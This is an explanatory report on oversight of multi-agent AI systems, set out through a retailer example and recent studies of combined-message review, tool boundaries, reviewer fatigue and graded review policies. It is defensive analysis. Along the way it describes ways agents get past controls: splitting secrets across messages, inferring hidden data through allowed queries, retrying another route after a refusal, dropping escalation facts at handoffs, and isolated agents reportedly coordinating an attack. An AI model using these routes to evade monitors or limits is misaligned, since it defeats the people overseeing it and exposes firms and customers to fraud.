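A program can also check what information the agents' messages contain when combined. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the access code 1234. One agent holds "12", another holds "34", and a third joins the halves and proposes to send the code to someone. A reviewer that checks each message for the complete code won't find it in either half.

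The paper expresses this with a function R, which identifies the protected object in whatever messages it receives and returns ⊥ if it finds none. For messages a₁ to aₘ and a protected object z, the problem arises when

R({aᵢ}) = ⊥ for every single message, but R({a₁, …, aₘ}) = z.

Zhang and colleagues built a system named FlowReview to deal with such cases. It works in three stages:

1. It examines all the recorded messages and files together to identify the protected object.
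2. It compares the proposed action with a trusted permission, which specifies the object, the operation, the destination, the principal who is acting and the version of the policy.
3. An ordinary program makes the comparison again and either carries out the action or blocks it. The agents have no other way to act.

These details prevent an agent from treating permission to send the code to a customer's registered phone as permission to post it in a public chat.

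Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of seeing everything by changing only whether the reviewer read messages one at a time or together. The messages, proposed actions and permissions stayed the same.

| Use of the protected object | Messages reviewed one at a time | Messages reviewed together |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised uses allowed | 413 of 480 (86.0%) | 0 of 480 |
| Authorised uses completed | 459 of 480 (95.6%) | 459 of 480 (95.6%) |

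Combined review stopped every unauthorised use without blocking any additional legitimate ones. The researchers divided the objects so that each piece would pass, so the 86% does not estimate how often this happens at work. When they gave pieces to models and let them write their own messages, a model assembled an object and put it to an unauthorised use in only 3 of 60 cases. The models were also bad at assembling objects for legitimate purposes, and completed 15 of 60 authorised uses. The danger could therefore grow as models become better at combining information.

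### Stopping the wrong use and completing the right one

Zhang and colleagues count a test as a success only if the system blocks the prohibited use and completes the authorised one. If D is 1 when the prohibited use goes through and A is 1 when the authorised use is completed, the score is

C = (1 − D) · A.

In one set of tests, each task involved two similar values, one that the agents had to share and one that they had to keep secret. A run succeeded only if they did both, so a system that refuses everything or allows everything scores 0. An attacker could revise its attempts up to 24 times. A reviewer that looked only for sensitive kinds of content withheld the secret in about 88% of runs but never succeeded on both counts, because the two values looked equally sensitive. When the reviewer knew which value was which, the success rate rose to about 97%. Having a program delete the secret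 before anything left the system raised the rate above 99%.

No secret appeared word for word in the 2,304 runs of the complete system, but a secret can also leak in an altered form. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues replaced a reader that searched for exact text with one that decoded altered versions. The decoder let through fewer prohibited uses than the exact-text reader in 22 of 40 comparisons and more in 8. In one of those 8, it searched for a paraphrase and missed the original wording. A firm should therefore check for both exact and altered text.

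Even a reviewer with all the pieces may not recognise that they belong together. When the researchers spread a 16-field record across 15 agents, FlowReview failed to identify it in 19 of 168 runs, although every field was present. It allowed the prohibited action in those runs because its rule was to let unidentified objects through. Blocking them would have prevented this but would also have stopped legitimate uses. Adding agents that held no part of the record made no difference, so a firm can reduce the problem by splitting each record among fewer agents.

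Agents were also unreliable at reporting where information came from and what it allowed. Clearer field definitions raised the number of runs with a complete record of origins from 202 to 834 out of 840. But in 676 of those 840 runs, at least one agent misreported the permission that an outside message had claimed or the authority behind it. When ordinary software recorded the origins and a separate model received only the trusted permission and the proposed action, the model chose correctly in all 480 cases, a result that held for all four models tested.

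The final program also helped in an office simulation in which one agent passed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmful instruction alongside a legitimate task. The harmful action went through in 21 of 24 cases without FlowReview's controls and in none with them. The number of tasks the benchmark counted as successful rose from 9 to 21 with the controls, but this doesn't mean the agent became better at its work. The benchmark also fails a run for unwanted side effects, and the agent made exactly the prescribed legitimate call in five cases under both conditions. In one example, the agent scheduled the requested lunch both times, but without the controls it also forwarded a private email.

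FlowReview can protect only the objects and uses that someone has already defined. It would still approve the kettle fraud if the retailer used the exact payment approvals suggested earlier and the account number in the approval came from the supplier's record. To prevent this, the permission would also have to require that the supplier had confirmed the account by phone.

### A ceiling at the tool boundary

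A firm can also limit what each agent receives, which leaves fewer pieces of information to combine. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a program that sits between agents and their tools. It checks each call before the tool acts, and removes forbidden records and fields from the response before the agent's model reads it.

The person responsible for the data sets a ceiling in an owner policy. A second policy for a particular agent can lower the ceiling but never raise it. If T(S) is the set of exchanges that the owner's policy S allows, and T(S, A) is the set allowed once the agent's policy A also applies, then

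T(S, A) ⊆ T(S).

At the retailer, the finance manager could write an owner policy that lets agents read supplier records but not change account numbers. The team that runs the support agent could then hide the account numbers from that agent, but could not give it permission to edit them. Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the order of the rules does not affect the result. The proof assumes that the owner's policy is correct.

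The team ran 3,621 trials, testing four models on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two programs for managing work requests. A trial counted as a "trace failure" if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took effect. In the main comparison, the team gave all the agents the same written rules about handling data and added the boundary for half of the trials.

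| Outcome | Written rules only | Written rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Request fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work completed safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Some scenarios had many more tasks than others. When Millstone and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, the boundary reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) and increased safe, useful completion by 21.8 points.

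Fulfilled requests fell partly because the policy refused ten of the 71 tasks outright and held two for approval. Agents under the boundary completed none of these twelve, which accounts for most of the fall if agents without the boundary completed them about as often as other tasks. But these agents also completed only 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the boundary altered a request or response, so it probably interfered with some legitimate work. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, which is too few to estimate how often the boundary would hinder ordinary work.

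Millstone and colleagues also tried a reviewer inside the conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, a second model read each of its messages and could replace an unsafe one. The trace failure rate was 58.6% with the reviewer, compared with 0.0% with the boundary, and agents fulfilled 58.7% of requests, compared with 66.2%. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls. The high failure rate follows partly from the definition of failure, because the reviewer saw a message only after the tools had run and so could not have kept protected data from the agent or prevented a forbidden change. The result still matters to a firm that relies on reading its agents' messages, because an agent may already have made a payment by the time its message is reviewed.

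The researchers work for Redpanda, a data company with its own production version of the system. The tests used simulated services, and a fault in the simulation affected 116 trials, but excluding these changed the main result only slightly, to 40.5 points.

The boundary sometimes failed to protect information that agents could piece together. In four trials, agents worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the usual format of the company's addresses. In another, an agent could not read the email field but could search it, so it asked how many records contained "@partner", then "yara", then "singh". Each query was allowed, but together the counts revealed what the policy was supposed to hide. The tested version could not limit a series of queries or payments, so it would not stop the five payments of $9,900. It also does not control messages that agents send directly to each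 other. A firm that uses such a boundary still needs to review the combined result of its agents' actions.

### Oversight that cannot keep pace

If a person needs 15 minutes to reconstruct a whole chain, reviewing the chains behind the retailer's four daily payments takes an hour, but reviewing those behind its 200 refunds would take 50 hours. The retailer should therefore have a person review the chains that end in payments and use programs to check for simpler combinations, such as repeated refunds to one customer.

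Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's workload. If requests exceed the cap, the firm should slow the agents down, pause less important work or add reviewers. They also warn that complete logs may not be enough, because the reasons for a decision can be scattered across several agents' conversations. A firm can test whether its logs are enough by giving reviewers finished work and asking them to explain what happened, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have stepped in. Reviewers who miss a handoff when they have plenty of time will probably miss it on a busy day too.

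The official workflow may also leave out some of the ways agents affect each other. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated during a security evaluation in July had acted together in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A reviewer therefore needs a record of the messages and shared files that agents actually used.

### Agents that answer to different organisations

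The kettle supplier may have its own agent for sending invoices, so part of the chain can lie outside the retailer. Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers by the rules their agents share. The last column of the table applies the tiers to the standard of evidence.

| Tier | Example | What the retailer's reviewer can see | What a shared standard can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
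| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | The retailer's own support, matching and payments agents | All the retailer's records | One set of rules that the retailer enforces |
| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | A supplier's agent in a marketplace | The retailer's records and whatever the others agree to share | Agreed definitions, formats and signed records |
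| Open environment: no common rules | An unknown agent that asks for a refund | The retailer's records and the other agent's claims | The retailer's own rules, applied to claims from a stranger |

A firm can misjudge its tier. Reid and colleagues point out that a system designed for human customers changes once a customer sends an agent, because the firm doesn't control that agent.

In the federated tier, organisations first have to agree on what words mean. The supplier's agent might mark an invoice "authorised" because a sales manager approved it, while the retailer's agent interprets the word to mean that the retailer agreed to pay. A structured handoff would pass on the word without revealing the misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues recommend defining such words in the agreement and having both agents restate a deal's terms before they commit to it.

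The organisations also need records that can be linked. Each can log only what happens on its own side, so an investigator may be unable to follow a payment across the boundary. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation sign the record of its agents' actions, with identities that the others can verify. A signature does not prove that the supplier's record is true, but the retailer can use it to hold the supplier to that record in a dispute.

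Authority can also change while agents are negotiating. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager might simply cancel the order, but here an outside seller has an agreement and may already have shipped the goods. The agent should check its authority again immediately before committing, and a cooling-off period would give the buyer a chance to withdraw. Zhang and colleagues found that rereading the current policy kept agents from taking wrong actions after a change and let them complete the newly authorised action.

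Some patterns can't be seen by any single participant. If a fraudster uses the same bank account to cheat 20 retailers, each retailer sees only one payment to an unfamiliar account. A marketplace that compared payments across all 20 could detect the pattern. Such monitoring need not expose customer data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead.

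Each participant can set its own approval threshold, since a large retailer may accept a risk that would ruin a small one. But they need to tell each other what they checked, how they checked it and what they left unchecked, so that each can apply its threshold. They should also test their agents together, since the retailer can't inspect the supplier's agent or predict how it will respond. If joint tests aren't possible, Reid and colleagues suggest building simulated counterparts, though the results will only be as good as the retailer's guesses about the real ones.

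In an open environment, the retailer has no agreement to rely on. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any unknown agent may be hostile, even if it has cooperated so far, and restricting what the firm's own agent can do in response. For instance, the support agent could send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. An unknown agent might still obtain an undeserved refund, but it could not redirect the money to itself.

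## Arguments for and against one review policy for all agents

The retailer could avoid most of this sorting with a uniform policy, which sets one approval threshold and one review level for every agent and action. A graded policy, which varies both by decision, is worth more to the retailer. How much more depends on who would do the reviewing under the uniform policy and how often the retailer would sort decisions wrongly.

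### The case against a uniform policy

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions differ in what they put at stake.
2. Reviewers have limited attention.
3. Strict review has costs, including its price, delays and false blocks.
4. A single policy will therefore be too strict for some decisions or too lax for others.

Suppose a note, a refund, a merge and a payment are each 5% likely to be bad. On average, allowing the note gains the retailer $1.80 and allowing the refund gains $7.50. The merge breaks even, and the payment loses $2,000. A uniform threshold of 1% would stop the payment but also the note and the refund, while one of 20% would allow all four.

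People's needs differ too. Michael and Roesner give the example of an agent that may send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate a traveller who books through a small specialist agency and be too loose for one who never wants an agent to send the details.

The next table applies the earlier formula for the value of a review to a full day of the retailer's actions. A person catches 95% of bad actions for $5 a review, and a model catches 80% for $0.05. Under the graded policy, nobody reviews notes, the model reviews refunds and merges, and a person reviews payments. The figures are gains or losses compared with no review, rounded to the nearest dollar.

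| Policy | Notes | Refunds | Merges | Payments | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything | −$5,001 | −$944 | +$603 | +$1,841 | −$3,500 |
| The model reviews everything | −$54 | +$34 | +$708 | +$1,564 | +$2,252 |
| Graded | $0 | +$34 | +$708 | +$1,841 | +$2,583 |

Having a person review everything is worse than having no review, because it costs $5,000 a day to check notes that put only $20 at risk. Having the model review everything is a much better uniform policy, with 87% of the graded policy's gain. The graded policy is still worth $331 a day more than model review alone, about $277 from having a person review payments and $54 from not reviewing notes.

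### When the ranking changes

Human review of everything would match model review of everything only if each human review cost about $0.41. Model review and the graded policy are closer. The table shows how far each assumption would have to change, with the others fixed, for uniform model review to become the better choice.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Uniform model review is better if it is |
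|---|---|---|
| Share of bad payments that the person catches | 95% | Below 78% |
| Average loss from a bad note | $2 | Above $43 |
| Share of payments that get no review because of a wrong label | 0% | Above 18% |
| Daily cost of maintaining the grades | $0 | Above $331 |

The estimated loss from a bad note could easily be too low. In the earlier example, one bad note in a thousand led to a $49,500 fraud, and the average loss per bad note was $51.50. At that loss, the uniform model review would be worth $2,648 a day, compared with $2,583 for a graded policy that still ignored notes. A graded policy that sent notes to the model would be worth $2,926, but only if the retailer had noticed the danger.

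The argument against uniformity therefore also depends on the organisation being able to tell its decisions apart reliably and with little effort. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it can.

### Evidence that people review too much badly

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which presents the tests behind that decision, reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. As with the retailer's payments, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they think harder about a whole task than about a single command, though plans may also need changes more often.

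Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

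Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea of approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue also explains only part of the failure. Testers who had seen few prompts still missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fewer prompts alone would not have made them good reviewers.

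The vendor ran this test on its own product. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer protecting a real project. Every test command was dangerous, so the comparison doesn't measure how often safe commands are blocked.

Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to modes, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which amounts to a graded policy.

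Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) could keep prompting and approving without thinking about the content, so a firm can't measure oversight by counting approvals. They also paid more attention when they thought the stakes were high, which is an informal way of grading decisions by their stakes.

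*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates the effect of fatigue. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each further review. The reliability at review number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − 25)).

In the paper's simulation, the reviewer catches 50% of dangerous actions at the 50th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. When the reviewer checked all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. The paper assumes this decline from fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that more review can reduce safety if people tire in roughly this way. An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose by surrounding a harmful request with routine ones, which is harder if the system escalates fewer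 routine requests.

If the vendor's test results held for the retailer's payments, people would catch 13.6% of bad payments and the model 89%, so the model should review payments as well. Grading's only remaining advantage would be the $52 a day saved by not reviewing notes. But a finance manager who checks four payments a day against documents is in a very different position from a tester approving commands, so the retailer should test its own reviewer before assuming a catch rate of either 95% or 13.6%.

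A review policy should also include checks for declining attention among reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether people spend longer on more complex actions. It recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. Rotation may also help with a slower problem that Reid and colleagues describe, in which people who rely on automated work lose the skills to check it.

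### When strict rules lead people to switch them off

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or exposed files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Some reports had both problems.

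Rigid rules contributed to 130 reports, some because they allowed too much and others because they got in the way. One user switched off a program's delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Public reports can't show how often such failures happen, because people seldom post about a prompt that worked. But users may abandon strict uniform policies, a weakness these reports do illustrate. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

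Zhong and colleagues propose reviewing the results of commands instead of the commands. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user immediately only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo that. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed less of the user's attention with it. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and YoloFS held the changes in the other 3 for the user to decide on.

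The approach lowers the loss from a bad action, so the action needs less review beforehand. The retailer could likewise limit the loss from a bad merge by releasing it to a test version of the shop first, but not the loss from a bad payment that has already left its bank.

### An experiment in which grading did worse

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* provides experimental evidence on the other side. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

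| Group | Overreaching actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Participant decides on every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model passes some actions to the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Participant sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, participants who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the model group, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed nearly all the required actions in every group.

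The 35 participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, while participants who decided on everything approved 40%. The experiment doesn't establish why. In the simulated day, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of the 35 chose it.

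The setting suited uniform review, because 18 prompts are too few to cause much fatigue. The participants also had nothing at stake, and their four categories were too broad to separate a taxi they had asked for from an airport lounge pass they hadn't. A firm can write narrower rules, but it should not count "ask a person" as protection unless that person has the time and evidence to decide better than a rule would.

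### One policy text, different results

A uniform policy may also produce uneven behavior, because different models can respond differently to the same instructions. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, gave sixteen models the same shopping instructions. In one test, an item was running low and its description left out the feature that mattered most to the shopper. When instructed to be cautious, all the models held back. When instructed to just buy the best match, several Gemini models still held back at least 90% of the time, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B never did.

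Shimizu and colleagues then gave each model a card of written rules based on one person's choices. The cards reduced unauthorised purchases for all sixteen models, but by different amounts. In cases where the model should not have bought, GPT-5-mini's purchase rate fell from 74% to 20%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 87% to 48%. If the retailer gave both models the same card, this single policy would leave a higher risk of unauthorised purchases with Qwen3-Next-80B than with GPT-5-mini.

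Models reviewing the same response can also disagree about whether it follows a rule. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, asked five models whether thousands of responses complied with rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. Many of these rules were vague, such as one requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Telling the models to interpret a rule narrowly, broadly or by some other legal method usually reduced disagreement, though the best method depended on the rule.

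The choice of reviewer can greatly change a measured violation rate. In *BMMS* (2026), three models judged GPT-4o's behaviour on the same 40 test cases against the same rules and found violations in 22.5%, 35.0% and 42.5% of cases. The rate reported by an auditor who used only one of these models could therefore nearly double depending on which one they chose.

The wording and length of a policy can change how a model applies it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case where replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" changed a model's verdict on an action from safe to unauthorised disclosure. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), between 65% and 79% of rules, depending on the model, produced significantly different verdicts when applied as part of a full set than when applied alone. Almost all the changes were towards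 leniency. A firm that puts the rules for all its agents into one long document may therefore weaken each rule.

A firm can reduce these differences by turning rules into conditions that a program can check, such as whether two account numbers match. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) recommends this after finding that no automatic evaluator judged policy compliance better than a rule that always answered "compliant". Where a rule requires judgement, the retailer should test all its reviewers on the same cases, because reviewers can read the same rule and still reach different decisions.

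### The case for a uniform policy

Supporters of a single review policy can accept that stakes differ between decisions and still argue that organisations will sort decisions so badly that the errors outweigh the benefits of sorting.

A uniform policy is easy to audit. If the retailer's model must review every action, an auditor can compare the number of reviews with the day's 1,254 actions. Under a graded policy, the auditor must also decide whether each unreviewed action belonged to an exempt class, which requires knowing what the action did.

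A single policy also avoids disputes about which category an action belongs to. If a person must review refunds of $100 or more, staff have to decide whether a $95 refund with $10 for postage counts. An employee in a hurry has a reason to prefer the answer that avoids a review. Finer categories settle some disputes but create more boundaries. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that coarse risk categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

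A uniform policy doesn't depend on correct risk labels, which are hard to get. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three language models played reviewers with different attitudes and labelled the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer marked 87 as safe and the cautious one marked 45. This shows how much attitude can affect a label, but not how much people would disagree, since the reviewers were models.

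*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* separately tests a model that sorts tools by their consequences. When the researcher simulated a ban on each category, the model's labels missed 14% of the tools the ban should have covered and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was confident in most of its mistakes.

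If the retailer's sorting program let 14% of payments through without review, the graded policy would lose $258 of its $331 daily advantage. The real loss could be greater because fraudsters would try to make their payments look routine, which would put a disproportionate share of bad payments in the unreviewed group.

The best argument for a uniform policy is that a cheap model reviewing everything achieves most of the gain without labels. Better models would strengthen this argument. Once the model caught more than 94% of bad payments at the same price, having a person review payments would no longer be worth the extra cost, and graded review would save the retailer only about $50 a day, by leaving notes unreviewed.

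This argument doesn't support having people review everything, which is what many organisations mean by a strict uniform policy. It also holds only if the model reviewer's catch rate stays the same when people try to deceive it. Since every payment would depend on that one model, a fraudster who found a weakness could exploit it repeatedly.

### Faults of graded policies and their remedies

#### Wrong labels

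Firms often label decisions by whatever is easiest to see, such as the name of a tool. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) points out that two uses of the same tool can belong in different risk classes. For example, an agent might use one tool to read a single customer's record or to export every customer's record.

Counting an agent's tools can also mislead. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of a read-only agent with 60 low-risk tools. A simple sum of its impact, autonomy and tools would rank it among the riskiest. The paper instead uses the score

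R = 0.6 · (I · A) + 0.4 · T,

where I is impact, A is autonomy and T is the risk from tools, capped at 20. The agent has I = 2, A = 1 and T = 20, so it scores 9.2 out of a possible 38 and falls in the lowest class. The cap and weights are choices that another firm might make differently, and a low score would still be wrong if the records the agent reads are highly confidential.

The retailer should label actions by the outcomes they can lead to, and give unlabelled actions the stricter review. It should review the labels whenever it uses an agent for something new. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that firms carry safeguards designed for low-risk uses into high-risk ones because they deploy agents faster than they assess them.

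#### Tasks split below a limit

An agent can stay under any limit on single actions while taking several that together exceed it, as with the five $9,900 payments described earlier. This can happen without bad intent if the agent divides a job into convenient pieces.

A program can count totals across all the agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a central policy engine that evaluates an agent's proposed action using the agent's identity, the steps it has already taken and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The retailer could use such a record to send a refund to a person for review once a customer's refunds exceed $200 in a month, whichever agents issued them. A customer with several accounts could still stay under the limit on each one, so the program should also count by payment card and delivery address.

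*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) addresses the same concern in the initial risk rating, using twelve criteria that include harm through accumulation and an agent's control over other agents. The rating can help identify which agents need a running total, but that total still has to be kept separately.

#### Work that moves to the least-reviewed agent

When two agents can produce the same result, work will tend to move to the one that gets less review. Employees may learn which agent finishes fastest. Agents can also cause this shift. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that they look for another route after a refusal.

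Setting the level of review by outcome removes most of the incentive to route work through agents that get less review, because a person then reviews a payment whichever agent makes it. When an agent delegates part of its task to a helper, the helper's actions should also get at least as much review as the agent's own would have.

Agents don't reliably pass these requirements along. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, gave models the same bank policy and had them process simulated customers in three arrangements: one agent, a three-stage pipeline, and a coordinator with subagents. The single agent had no handoffs and lost none of the facts it found. When a fact that agents had found needed to cross two handoffs, Qwen2.5-32B lost it in 56% of cases in the pipeline and 85% with subagents. The stronger GPT-4.1-mini lost it in 3% and 6% of cases.

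The agents escalated too little when a warning sign disappeared and too much when a reassuring fact disappeared. Only 8 of the 596 runs in the main test met all the requirements, so neither model was close to ready for the job. The retailer should have a program attach the review level to a delegated task, so that the level doesn't depend on what an agent includes in a summary.

#### Grades that go stale

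A grade that was right when a firm set it can become wrong within a few months. The retailer's notes were harmless until the support agent began copying account numbers from them, even though the research agent had not changed.

Limits based on past behaviour can still become outdated. *RATION* (2026) sets limits for each kind of task at the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs, so that only unusually large or frequent actions exceed them. If prices rose, a support agent's ordinary refunds would begin to exceed an old limit. If the agent gained a new tool, its history would contain no information about the tool's risks.

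Exceptions also accumulate. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code in June 2026 had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and the share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The retailer should give every exception an expiry date and review an agent's grades when the agent gets a new tool or model, or when another agent starts to use its output.

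### Random checks and a minimum for every action

Those remedies address faults the retailer can anticipate, and random checks at every review level can reveal others. Suppose 1% of notes now include suppliers' account numbers and nobody has noticed. If a person reads 20 random notes a day, the chance of finding one is about 18% on the first day (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 94% within two weeks. At $5 a check, this costs $100 a day, less than a third of the graded policy's advantage. Once the retailer knows about the problem, a program can search every note for account numbers at almost no cost.

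A minimum level of review for every action limits the damage done before anyone notices a wrong label. This minimum can include absolute prohibitions. For example, Anthropic's auto mode is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to outsiders, even if the user asks. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or do it themselves.

The minimum can also include a review that takes little human time. Shimizu and colleagues had a separate model check before each purchase whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern. If it didn't, the agent had to ask the shopper. With the most permissive instruction, the check prevented every purchase based on inadequate information and led to 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agents had always asked. The researchers had removed or altered the information themselves,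 so the gaps may have been easier to spot than on a real shopping site.

They recommend this check as a common minimum, with each shopper's own limits added to it. The fifteen people who judged the test purchases often disagreed about what an agent should buy without asking. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's choices predicted with a median accuracy of 79% whether that person would allow other purchases.

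Having the model review notes would cost the retailer a net $54 a day if notes are as harmless as they seem. The review would pay for itself if more than about one bad note in 7,400 led to a $49,500 fraud, or roughly one fraud every two years. The retailer probably can't rule that out. With model review as the minimum, a graded policy would be worth about $2,530 a day, still $277 more than having the model review everything.

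### One standard of evidence with varying amounts of review

A firm can vary thresholds and review levels and still keep some of the benefits of uniformity by requiring every agent to record its evidence in the same format. If the retailer later found that it had misclassified notes, it could search the source fields for account numbers marked "unconfirmed" and trace where each one went. Without a common format, it would have to reconstruct thousands of decisions.

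Common records also make disputes easier to settle. Staff who disagree about whether an action needs a person's approval can check the recorded answers to the four questions. They may still disagree about how much risk to accept, but they will be less likely to mistake that for a disagreement about the facts.

The compromise keeps the main weakness of a graded policy, since someone still has to draw the boundaries. The common standard can also fail if reviewers apply it differently, as Qwen and Mistral did when they reacted in opposite ways to the same review form. Giving every reviewer the same test cases, adding random checks and requiring a minimum review reduce these risks, but the retailer's $331 advantage would cover these measures only if the checks were cheap. A firm with a larger gap between the stakes of its decisions could spend more on them.

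OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, combines graded review with prohibitions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

Setting different levels of review has little benefit for a firm whose agents all do similar work. If a firm doesn't yet know what effects its agents can have, it shouldn't trust its own risk labels. It could start by having a model review every action and a person approve any action that is hard or impossible to undo. Once it has records of how often each kind of action goes wrong and how much harm results, it can reduce review for one kind at a time and still check a sample of the actions that no longer get routine review.
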